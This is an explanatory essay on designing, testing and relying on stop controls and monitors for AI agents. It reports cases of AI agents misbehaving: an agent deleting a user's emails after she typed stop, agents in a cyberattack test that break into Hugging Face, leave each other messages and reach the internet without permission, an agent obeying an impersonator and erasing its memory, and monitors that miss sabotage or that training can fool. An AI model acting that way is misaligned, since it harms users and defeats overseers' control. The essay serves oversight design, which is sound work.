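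False alarms become more likely when the probe checks an agent many times during one job. Gao calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per check becomes 40% over 10 checks and 64% over 20, if the errors are independent. The typical coding session recorded by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had 59 actions. If the probe checked every action, about 95% of harmless sessions that long would set off the lamp at least once. Errors within a session are probably correlated, which would lower the figure.

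Published scores for probes can hide this problem. Researchers often report the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On this measure, a perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Gao tested a probe on an agent that had received malicious instructions hidden in a tool's results, with ten attempts at each task. The probe got 0.92, but with the threshold set to give false alarms in no more than 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 19% to 20% on new cases.

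Gao had required at least 40 harmful cases for a firm conclusion but got 38, so the result is provisional. In two other settings, probes combined with information from the text caught 64% and 72% of bad cases at the 5% threshold. These rates are high enough to help choose which cases to review, but far too low for a dependable alarm.

Setting a strict threshold also takes a lot of test data. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless jobs to be 95% confident that false alarms affect no more than 5% of jobs. For a limit of 0.1%, the formula gives about 3,000. The test jobs must also resemble the agent's later jobs, which is difficult to guarantee when people use the agent for many kinds of work.

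A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's result when its score was very high or very low and passed uncertain cases to a language model. With about 8% of cases passed on, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margin was uncertain. If a second checker in the lamp example were also 95% accurate in both directions and made independent errors, about one in four of the cases flagged by both would be real. The pair would miss about 10% of the real cases, compared with 5% for the lamp alone.

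The lamp could also trigger a short pause instead of an emergency stop. When it lights, the running program could hold the agent's next irreversible action for a few seconds while the second check runs, and only then page a member of staff. Reading the lamp only before irreversible actions would help even more. In the coding sessions, about one action in 310 was irreversible, so 100,000 harmless actions would lead to roughly 16 false alarms instead of 5,000. The lamp would then miss problems during other actions, but those actions can be undone.

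### Should developers expose internal state?

Accountability is one of the better reasons to display a model's internal state. TalkTuner's users discovered that the chatbot gave shorter answers to people it represented as less educated. Someone who saw only her own conversation could not have known this. If an agent causes damage, saved readings could help investigators tell an honest mistake from something worse. Viégas and Wattenberg add that society can't set limits on something nobody measures, just as a speed limit is of little use to a driver without a speedometer.

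Early warning is another reason to display a model's internal state. In the blackmail test, the worrying words appeared before the model had written anything, when an action log would still have been empty. A reading at that point leaves the operator time to hold the first harmful request. The operator would also have information that the model may not have, which could matter if the model worked against her.

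The participants' privacy worries are a serious objection. A guess about someone's income or age is sensitive whether or not it is correct. Hiding the guess doesn't remove it from the model, and the user who wanted to see and adjust hers had a good point. But once software has extracted and labelled the guess, a company can easily store it, sell it or lose it in a data breach. A dashboard should probably extract such guesses during the conversation, show them only to the user and delete them afterwards.

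Developers also have a commercial reason to keep detailed reasoning and internal readings secret, because a competitor could collect them and use them to train its own model. This may justify giving the public only summaries, but it is a weak reason to withhold full readings from the developer's own operators or from outside auditors who have agreed to keep them confidential.

False confidence may do more damage, because a row of dark lamps looks like an all-clear even though it covers only the properties for which somebody has built a probe. Magentic-UI's users became more confident in wrong answers when they saw green ticks, and people could easily trust a reading from "inside the model" more than a tick. A display can reduce this effect by showing how often each lamp has been wrong and by never combining the lamps into a single "safe" sign.

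The hardest objection to design around is that training can make the display unreliable. Suppose a developer displays a deception score, customers complain when it rises, and the developer trains the next model to keep it low. The model may become more honest, or it may learn to represent deception in a form that the probe doesn't detect, and the display would look equally reassuring in both cases. Korbak and colleagues raise this problem for written reasoning. Showing the reasoning to users would let them report problems, but could also push developers to make it look safe. The paper doesn't recommend for or against showing it.

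A developer can put indirect pressure on a probe without training on its score. If the developer always releases the version with the lowest score, it is still selecting for models that the probe classifies as honest. But training can also change a readout and the behaviour together. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then appeared in its readout during uninterrupted work, and its behaviour improved. When the researchers removed those representations, most of the improvement disappeared. They had checked the behaviour separately, because the new words alone would have been weak evidence that it had improved.

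A developer could reserve some probes and never use them in training, in choosing which version to release or in any public display. If the displayed scores improved from one model to the next while scores from the reserved probes stayed the same, the developer would have reason to suspect that the display had become less accurate.

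## How should the stop control itself be designed?

An operator who learns from a display that an agent is going wrong has to find the stop control, operate it and see whether it worked. Somebody has to release the control afterwards, and somebody has to keep it working between emergencies. Engineers worked out long ago how to design machinery stops for many of these tasks, and ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, sets out their solutions. Its main rules suit agents with fairly small changes.

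### Five rules for a red button

The last column applies five of the standard's rules to the agent that pays suppliers' invoices.

| Rule | On a machine | For the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| The stop is always available | The button works in every operating mode | The button works while the model is producing text and while the program is waiting for the bank |
| The stop has priority over all other functions | No start command or automatic cycle overrides it | The stop never waits in a queue behind requests from the model, sub-agents or scheduled jobs |
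| The stop latches | The button stays down after the worker lets go | A stored setting keeps the agent stopped, even if the server restarts |
| Only a deliberate action resets it | A worker twists or pulls the button to release it | A person releases the stop, and neither the agent nor a timer can do so |
| Resetting does not restart the machine | The machine waits for a separate start command | The agent waits until somebody has reviewed the unpaid invoices and told it to continue |

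Availability is probably the hardest of these for software. A running program that does one thing at a time won't process a click until the bank has answered its last request, and a frozen web page may never send the click. A small separate program should therefore receive and store the stop, and the running program should check that program for a stop before every request. If it can't reach the small program, it should send no requests.

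Latching can fail because companies often set up servers to restart any program that crashes, and a killed program may look like a crashed one. The clerk could kill the payments program and find it paying suppliers again a few seconds later. To prevent this, the restarted program has to read the stored stop before it does anything else.

ISO 13850 treats an emergency stop as an addition to other protection, not a replacement for it. A saw needs a guard over the blade even if it has a good stop button. For an AI agent, the equivalent safeguards are limited credentials and rules that put large payments or deletions on hold, which work even when nobody is watching.

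### Finding the control

Emergency stop buttons on machines are red, normally on a yellow background, so a worker who is new to a factory can recognise one. AI agents have no such convention. One agent stops when the user clicks a small square, another when she presses the Escape key, and a third only from an administrator's menu. A company that uses several agents can at least put the stop control in the same place, with the same label, on every screen.

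The control may also move or disappear after an update. Feng and colleagues worry that developers could remove oversight features for convenience, under market pressure or because of A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. If an A/B test measured success by completed jobs, a version with a less visible stop button might well score higher, since fewer people would interrupt the agent.

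People should be able to stop an agent from any device they can watch it on. In February 2026 a researcher at Meta could follow an agent's progress on her phone but had to run to another computer to halt it.

### The stop that Summer Yue typed

Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. She later said this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. OpenClaw then replaced the conversation with a shorter version that left out her instruction to wait.

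Yue's screenshots in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* show her OpenClaw agent announcing that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue typed "do not do that" and "stop, OpenClaw" (translated from the Finnish in Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa*), but the deletions continued. She ran to the Mac mini where the agent was running and killed all its processes, but it had already removed more than 200 emails.

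The story is based on Yue's own posts and screenshots. She had little reason to invent it, since she called it a rookie mistake and it made her "the most talked about person at Meta" for a day (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear whether the model received her messages and carried on or OpenClaw held them back until the model had finished, but she would have lost her email either way.

OpenClaw may already have had a suitable stop control. Commenters told Yue that its code recognised a message consisting only of the word "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. If so, the control was hidden, and she failed to trigger it because she added the agent's name.

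OpenClaw expanded its list of stop phrases in version 2026.2.24 to include "stop openclaw", "please stop" and equivalents in several other languages, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The exact message "do not do that" also works as a stop command. The program now ignores punctuation at the end, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The notes don't mention Yue, but two of the phrases closely match what she reportedly typed, so her case probably prompted the change.

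A typed stop command can work in two ways. If the program running the model checks each message against a list of stop commands and halts before the model receives it, the message acts like a stop button. If the program passes the message to the model, the message is only a request. Users type both into the same text box and usually can't tell which one they are sending.

OpenClaw still requires the whole message to match, so "Stop deleting my emails" would presumably go to the model. This strictness keeps ordinary instructions, such as "Stop the newsletter going to spam", from triggering the stop control. But the program could instead pause whenever a message contains a word like "stop" and ask what the user meant. The user could undo a mistaken pause with one click. A button is still better, because users don't have to guess which words will work.

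Even a cooperative model may be unable to carry out a stop. In early 2026, researchers testing agents on the chat service Discord saw this with an agent named Ash. Ash had published the names of six people without their consent, and one of them, who was not its owner, demanded bigger and bigger amends. Ash agreed to leave the server and announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. But it replied again whenever someone new addressed it, because it could not filter incoming messages or halt its own processing.

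An agent's promises have the same weakness. After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval first. Tom's Hardware notes that this file is kept when a conversation is shortened. That is an improvement, but the rule still works only if the model follows it. Credentials that let the agent read and label her email but not delete it would have enforced her instruction even after the model had lost it.

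### Knowing that it worked

A latched button on a machine visibly stays down after somebody presses it, but that doesn't show whether the machine has stopped. The valve lamp at Three Mile Island had the same flaw. An agent's stop control should distinguish between a stop that the program has received, one that outside services have confirmed, and one that nobody has been able to confirm. If ten seconds pass without confirmation, the screen should offer the next stronger stop, such as revoking the agent's credentials, so that the operator doesn't have to think of it.

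Goedicke and colleagues would build this kind of feedback into the control. They propose "physically stateful interfaces", which are ordinary buttons, switches and knobs that the automated system can also move, so that their position shows its state. The controls have three kinds of behaviour:

- They set or reset themselves. A button that starts a network connection stays down while the system is connecting and pops up when it has finished.
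- They resist or hide. A button that joins a generator to the power grid gets easier to press as the generator comes into step with the grid.
- They draw attention to themselves. In a chemical plant close to its limits, the cover over the emergency stop opens, which signals that the system is uncertain.

A stop button on the clerk's desk could sink halfway when she pressed it and the rest of the way when the bank confirmed that no more payments were arriving. She could then feel whether the payments had stopped without reading a screen.

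But the first two kinds of behaviour would be dangerous in an emergency stop. A stop that can release itself breaks the rule of deliberate reset, and one that hides or resists is not always available. The opening cover has a subtler problem because operators may learn to treat a closed cover as a sign that all is well, yet an agent that is confidently deleting the wrong accounts would not trigger it to open. The signal that moves the control also has to come from software that the agent can't change.

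The early prototypes include a push button that can release itself and resist being pressed. Goedicke and colleagues say they need to make the mechanism sturdier and easier to reproduce before they can establish whether it works for people. They don't yet have evidence that such a control helps anyone stop a machine sooner or more appropriately.

### Releasing the stop

Releasing a stop safely may take an hour, far longer than pressing the button. Whoever releases the payments agent should first know why the clerk stopped it, and should discard the requests that the program was holding, because the model produced them before anyone had found the fault. The conversation may also need repair. If Yue had restarted her agent with the shortened conversation, the agent would still have lacked the instruction to wait.

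Restarting in stages limits the damage if the repair has failed. The agent could begin with credentials that only let it read invoices, then pay five while the clerk watches, and then pay the rest. Developers can do the same with whole models. Perez describes how Anthropic trained a classifier to block the method of bypassing safeguards that the government had cited, then restored access to its withdrawn models in stages.

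Two people may have stopped the same agent for different reasons. Factories handle this with a practice called lockout. Each worker who repairs a machine puts a personal padlock on its power switch, and nobody can turn the machine on until every worker has removed her own. Agents could work the same way. If the clerk has stopped the payments over wrong account numbers and an administrator has stopped them over a suspicious login, the agent should stay stopped until both have released it. If one of them is away, a colleague should be able to remove the absent person's lock with a second person's approval. Otherwise, suppliers could go unpaid while the clerk is on holiday.

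### Easy to press, or hard to press by accident

As with Toyota's three-second hold, protection against accidental presses can delay necessary ones, so the first press should immediately pause the agent's next request. Closing the job or revoking credentials is more disruptive if the press was a mistake. Requiring a second step for those actions is reasonable because the agent is already waiting.

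Even a pause can do harm, for example if the agent is moving money between two of the company's accounts and has withdrawn it from one but not yet paid it into the other. Feng and colleagues leave open whether an agent should abort at once or finish its current step. The choice is easier if the designer has defined the steps with stopping in mind. A withdrawal and its matching deposit can form one step, which the running program completes before it halts. The steps must stay short, because a program that treated all 100 invoices as one step would not halt until it had processed every invoice.

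Designers should also count accidental presses. If staff often stop the agent while trying to close a window, the button is in the wrong place, and moving it is better than adding an "Are you sure?" box. If there are no accidental presses at all, staff may be unable to find the button.

### Open to anyone, or only to people with permission

The argument for an open control, which anyone can use, is that the first person to notice harm may have no account with the system. That person could be a supplier receiving the same email every minute or a temporary worker at the next desk. But Perez points out that when everyone can stop something, people can do so without cause. A prankster or competitor could keep a company's service down all day by repeatedly stopping its agent.

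The tests on Discord showed what can happen when an agent judges identity for itself. A researcher who did not own the agent Ash changed their display name to "Chris", the name of its owner. This failed in their existing channel because Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions. It relied on the name and the tone of the messages, and complied with a request to shut down. It also deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and conversation records, and let the researcher change its name and reassign administrator access.

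A stranger using one false identity was able to shut down an agent, erase its memory and take over administrator access because the agent treated all three as parts of the same privilege. The shutdown was probably the least damaging. An owner can restart a halted agent in minutes, but can recover its memory only from a backup, and taking back administrator access may be harder still.

Designers can separate the power to pause an agent from the power to resume or change its work. Anyone who can see the agent at work could pause it, which would also alert an operator. Only people whose identity the running program has verified could end the pause, close the job, delete files or change who is in charge. If someone keeps pausing the agent for no reason, the operator can take away that person's access to the pause button. An agent that controls a hospital's cooling needs tighter rules on who can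 pause it, because stopping it may be what an attacker wants.

The identity check should also happen outside the model. The researchers who tricked Ash suggested writing the owner's user ID into its standing instructions, but acknowledged that this would be only a partial fix and specific to one platform. If the running program compared the ID before the model received the message, a persuasive tone would make no difference.

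Authentication should not delay authorized operators when they need to stop the system. If an operator has to find her phone and type a code before she can stop a payment, several more payments may go through in the meantime. She should instead prove her identity when she starts her shift. If her login expires, she should lose the ability to release the stop before she loses the ability to press it.

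### One button or several

A single stop button is easy to learn and leaves nothing to decide under pressure, but people hesitate to press it because restarting the whole job is disruptive. Graded controls avoid that restart by letting a clerk hold one suspicious payment while the rest of the job continues. However, if she faces six buttons while money is leaving the account, she may choose the weakest or take too long to choose.

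Herrmann argues that a good interface for partial interventions should let the user observe selected parts of the automated process, show or suggest the steps she could take, and make each step quick to start, end and undo. When several automated processes run at once, it should also help her find the right one. These requirements are sensible for a calm user, but such an interface would be demanding for someone who has just seen an agent delete her email.

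Letting the clerk stop the agent first and choose what to do afterwards solves most of this. One prominent button would always hold every new action by the agent and its sub-agents. The screen would then offer finer choices, such as resuming all but one payment, taking over by hand or closing the job. The clerk could still choose badly, but no new payments would go out while she decided. Experienced users could still have a separate control for holding a single payment, as long as it looked nothing like the main button.

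### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The agents included chat assistants, web-browsing agents and platforms on which companies build their own agents. Twenty had a documented way for the user to pause or stop them. Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents had none, although they can act without supervision. On some company platforms, the only choices are to stop every agent or to withdraw the agent from use.

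Some agents also give the user little chance to step in before they finish. Staufer and colleagues found that Perplexity's Comet browser and Browser Use's agent carry out tasks without letting the user take part along the way. Five of the 30 agents in the study had a watch mode for sensitive actions. Three coding agents asked for confirmation before changing files or running commands, and four browser agents asked only before risky steps such as payments.

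Ten of the agents showed a detailed record of their actions and their visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record. For many of the company platforms, it was unclear from the documents whether anyone could monitor a single job. A stop button on such a platform would be useful only if someone noticed the trouble from its results.

These counts are based on documentation, and the researchers did not test the controls. An agent may have a stop control that its maker never mentioned, or a documented one that works badly. Yue's case shows the limits of such counts, since OpenClaw apparently had a stop command that did not help her. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 responded with substantive comments. Some products will also have changed since the end of 2025.

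A company choosing an agent should ask the seller how to stop one job, what happens to an action in progress, and whether the stop stays in effect after a restart. If the seller can't answer, the company should assume that nobody has tested the stop control.

### A test routine

A stop control can fail for months without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it while things are going well. A new tool may bypass the program that checks for stops, or an update may move the button. The routine below would suit a company with an agent like the one that pays invoices. The intervals are starting points. An agent that changes every week or can do more damage needs shorter ones.

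| What to rehearse | How often | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops a harmless job at random moments, on a copy of the system | After every change to the model, the running program or its tools | Seconds until the last action, actions after the press, sub-agents still running |
| The same test with a frozen screen, a lost connection or a restarted server | Monthly | Whether the agent stops and stays stopped |
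| An operator has to stop a job without warning, from the device she normally uses | Every three months, and in a new operator's first week | Seconds to find the control, wrong controls tried, whether she can say what has stopped |
| Staff revoke the credentials and contact the bank as if the button had failed | Twice a year | Time to reach someone who can act, other programs that stop working |
| Someone without permission tries to release the stop or close the job | Twice a year | Whether the attempt succeeds and whether anyone receives an alert |
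| The operator releases the stop and restarts the job | After every operator drill | Time until normal work resumes, missing or duplicate payments |

The stop time in a drill should be measured at the bank or the mail server, or at test versions of them, because the agent's own log may show an immediate stop while requests it sent earlier are still taking effect. The company should also decide before the drill how long a stop may take. If the agent can send a payment every two seconds and the company could tolerate five wrong ones, the operator and the software together have about ten seconds to stop it.

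A handful of successful drills is weak evidence that a stop is reliable. A control that fails one time in ten will still pass ten independent tests about 35% of the time (0.9^10). After about 300 automated tests without a failure, the company could be 95% confident that the control fails less than 1% of the time under the tested conditions. Software can run that many tests overnight, but people can't, so drills are better for finding what confuses operators, such as a label that two of them misread.

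Drills should include people who did not design the control, because the designer already knows where the button is. They should also include the night shift and whoever covers for the usual operator on holiday. Feng and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators learn to check whether an agent's controls are present and behave as expected, which would also help buyers compare products. If an agent's stop control fails a drill, the company should take away the agent's permission to make payments until somebody has repaired the control and repeated the drill.

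## Can people notice trouble and stop it in time?

A stop control that passes every drill still takes time to use, and an agent keeps working until the stop takes effect. A simple formula gives the number of actions it gets through in the meantime:

actions before the halt = number of agents × actions per second × (time to detect + time to decide + time to reach the control + time to take effect)

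Suppose an agent acts every 10 seconds. Its operator needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, 20 to decide what to do and 15 to find the button, and the stop takes effect 5 seconds later. The agent takes 6 actions in those 60 seconds. If 700 agents work at the same pace and their operators need 30 minutes to stop them, each agent takes 180 actions, for a total of 126,000.

Most of those actions may be easy to reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify nearly a million actions that customers' agents requested. Only 0.8% of them, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 700 agents would take about 1,000 irreversible actions in half an hour. Slow operators would matter much less if those actions were held for approval, provided that the program running the agents recognised them and people read the requests.

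The formula also shows when people are too slow to stop the agents. If a company could tolerate 100 wrong actions, 700 agents at this pace would reach that limit in less than a second and a half. Nobody can notice a problem and press a button that quickly, so the company would need fewer agents, a slower pace or software that stops the agents automatically.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

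On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it took 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the stock market. The eighth still held old code, which kept placing orders without counting how many shares it had already traded. While handling 212 customer orders, the program made about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

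Knight had warnings before it lost any money. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error. The market did not open until 9:30. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings of shares building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But their screen didn't show the limit or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

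Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

A simple automatic limit would have worked much faster. The program built up unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At that average rate, it would have passed the account's $2 million limit in about a second. Knight already had software that shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they lost too much money, but it had nothing similar for the program that failed.

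The company could also have told its staff to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. Deployers of agents can write such a rule in advance. For example, they could require whoever notices that an agent's payments exceed the day's expected total to stop the agent without waiting for an explanation.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had weeks of warning before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off, and the agents went looking for the answers to the test. Most of this timeline comes from the account OpenAI published that August.

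| Date in 2026 | Who noticed what | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission | OpenAI's account mentions no stop |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked the activity to the cyberattack test | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
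| 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its production systems | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Nothing |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert at 12:03 UTC | OpenAI began stopping the active tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials | OpenAI blocked the test from running at all |

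On 27 June, OpenAI's responders detected the activity and knew which test it came from, but the weak point was deciding how to respond. Signs of an attack are easy to explain away during a test of cyberattacks, much as the staff at Three Mile Island explained away a hot pipe. OpenAI stopped the agents on 5 July, after the service crashed late the day before, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to each other mattered. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, within about a day of the restart, agents reached the internet again.

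Hugging Face also missed early signs. Several of its security tools produced alerts during the intrusion, but the company failed to connect them or raise their priority, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents entered its production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI.

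The agents were not especially fast, and the damage seems to have come mostly from how long the intrusion lasted. Investigators at Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions from 11 July, the busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds for the whole group. At that pace, a response within half an hour would have limited the agents to about 160 actions. The investigators may not have recovered every action, so the true pace may have been faster.

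On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the alert to make the first stops, and agents gained further access to its own systems in the meantime. OpenAI recognised its link to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. That was four days after Hugging Face's announcement, the delay Perez gives, but a week after Hugging Face had cut off the agents.

Stopping every copy of the model took longer still. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. It stopped the main model's training on 25 July, then found a little-used version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. An up-to-date list of running copies would have made the job much easier.

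The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did the agents' first two days in Hugging Face's production systems. There is no evidence that the timing caused the delays, but it is a good reason to hold some stop drills on weekends.

OpenAI's critical decisions have also had little outside scrutiny. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excludes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the slow response on 19 July.

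### OpenAI's thirty-minute rule

After the incident, OpenAI changed how it responds to alerts. The procedure now works as follows.

1. An AI monitor examines agents' written reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitor surfaces something worrying.
2. The most severe alerts, such as one about an agent breaking through an important security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
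3. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. OpenAI is also building software to end a test if nobody answers the page within a short time.

The third step is the most important improvement because it directly addresses the decision that went wrong. On 27 June, staff apparently needed a reason to stop the test. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alert was false to continue the test, which they could not have had because the alert was real.

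OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for. The monitor also relies partly on the chain of thought, which has become less informative in GPT-6 Astra. And the rule takes effect only when a page goes out, so if the monitor rated a serious alert as minor, the agents would keep running.

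The procedure is still slow relative to the time budget. If notification and investigation each lasted the full 30 minutes, the 700 agents in the illustration would take 252,000 actions before anyone had to pause them. OpenAI is developing tools that halt all tests of a given type at once, which should shorten the last step. According to Axios, OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

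### How well people watch

OpenAI's staff had an alert to respond to. Spotting trouble without one is harder. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the automation. Earlier research had shown that even a motivated observer struggles to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge added that operators lose their skills when the machine does the work, yet have to take over when the situation is unusually difficult. A very reliable system may therefore need especially well-trained operators.

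Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too readily, makes this worse. It includes overlooking a problem because the system gave no warning. For example, a person reviewing an agent's work may assume that a request is safe because the software didn't flag it.

Agents that ask permission before each action give their users more to do than a silent control panel would, but the requests become routine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of such requests.

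Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study of how often people catch dangerous permission requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, one permission request was changed to show a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

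Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. People caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences, and developers might take more care with their own company's data. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is low, and the decline over a session fits what Bainbridge described. A larger limitation is that the comparison used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the automatic check blocks harmless ones.

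People may do better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Many of the plan rejections probably concern taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people at least read the plans.

### How often users interrupt an agent

Users can also let an agent work and step in when they see a problem. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy measured how often they do so in Claude Code, using turns as the unit. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

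| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% | More than 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and watch for trouble. That may be right, but an agent that doesn't stop for approval also has more opportunities to go wrong in the middle of a turn, so the extra interruptions don't prove that experienced users watch more carefully.

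The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing serious harm was not among the five most common reasons. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether people could stop a dangerous agent, though it is informative about how they steer a programming agent.

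The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long. On the company's public interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. These figures cover one company's models, mostly in programming, and a Claude model did much of the classifying.

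Many rules still depend on a person catching the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded from the evidence that people can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that such oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame to the people supervising it. Green proposed requiring an agency to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate for the task and that its form of oversight works. For a company deploying an AI agent, that would mean planting errors and measuring how many the operators catch before relying on those operators.

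### What 1,213 incidents had in common

These experiments and cases involve only a few systems. Perez looked for a wider pattern in about 1,400 reported incidents of harm by AI. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 incidents for the analysis and found no stop in about 80% of them.

Perez then examined what had been missing in the incidents where somebody could have stopped the system but nobody did. The gap was mostly legal or institutional, such as a lack of authority to order a stop, when the harm was informational, economic or societal. It was mostly technical when the harm was physical or caused by an agent.

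These two problems need different remedies. If everyone who could press the stop button believes that the decision belongs to someone else, a better button won't help. Clarifying who has the authority to stop an agent won't protect its owner if it sells her investments before she can read the first confirmation.

But the 80% figure can't show how often people succeed, because a collection of harmful incidents leaves out the occasions when an operator stopped a system before it did any harm. Published accounts may also omit that somebody switched the system off afterwards. Some harms, such as a single false statement, may have been over before a stop could have helped. Using two models guards against errors specific to one of them, but both could misread the same vague report in the same way.

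### Automatic stops and human ones

Software can stop an agent within a fraction of a second, at any hour, however many checks it has already made. But it will also stop agents that are doing nothing wrong. If it acted on every warning from the hypothetical deception lamp, 53 of every 54 stops would be mistaken.

A deployer can compare the two costs directly. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, D the harm the agent would do while staff investigate, and F the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping at once makes sense if

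p × D > (1 − p) × F

With an alarm as poor as the deception lamp, stopping at once is worthwhile only if D is more than 53 times as large as F. That threshold can still be low, because a short pause can cost very little. If an unnecessary pause costs a company $20 in staff time, stopping at once is worthwhile when the delay would cost more than $1,060. An agent that sends $500 to a wrong account every 10 seconds would pass that amount with its third payment.

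F is much larger for some systems. Pausing a big training run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, and halting an agent that controls a hospital's cooling could endanger patients. The formula also leaves out the risk that staff will disconnect an alarm that is usually wrong. Where either problem is serious, the deployer can hold only the agent's irreversible actions.

Automatic stops also miss things. In Anthropic's tests of its sabotage monitoring, the monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 attacks. Axios reports that it missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. This result probably differs from the 89% for Claude Code because that test used obviously dangerous commands, whereas people had designed these attacks to slip through. An automatic stop is likely to be best at catching mistakes that a designer can describe in advance, such as a payment over a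 set limit or the deletion of too many records.

When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program goes back to asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic's own experiment suggests that this is a weak safeguard, because people approved most dangerous commands and did worst late in a session. It would be better to pause the job and show the user the agent's plan beside the blocked actions, so that she can make one important decision instead of many small ones.

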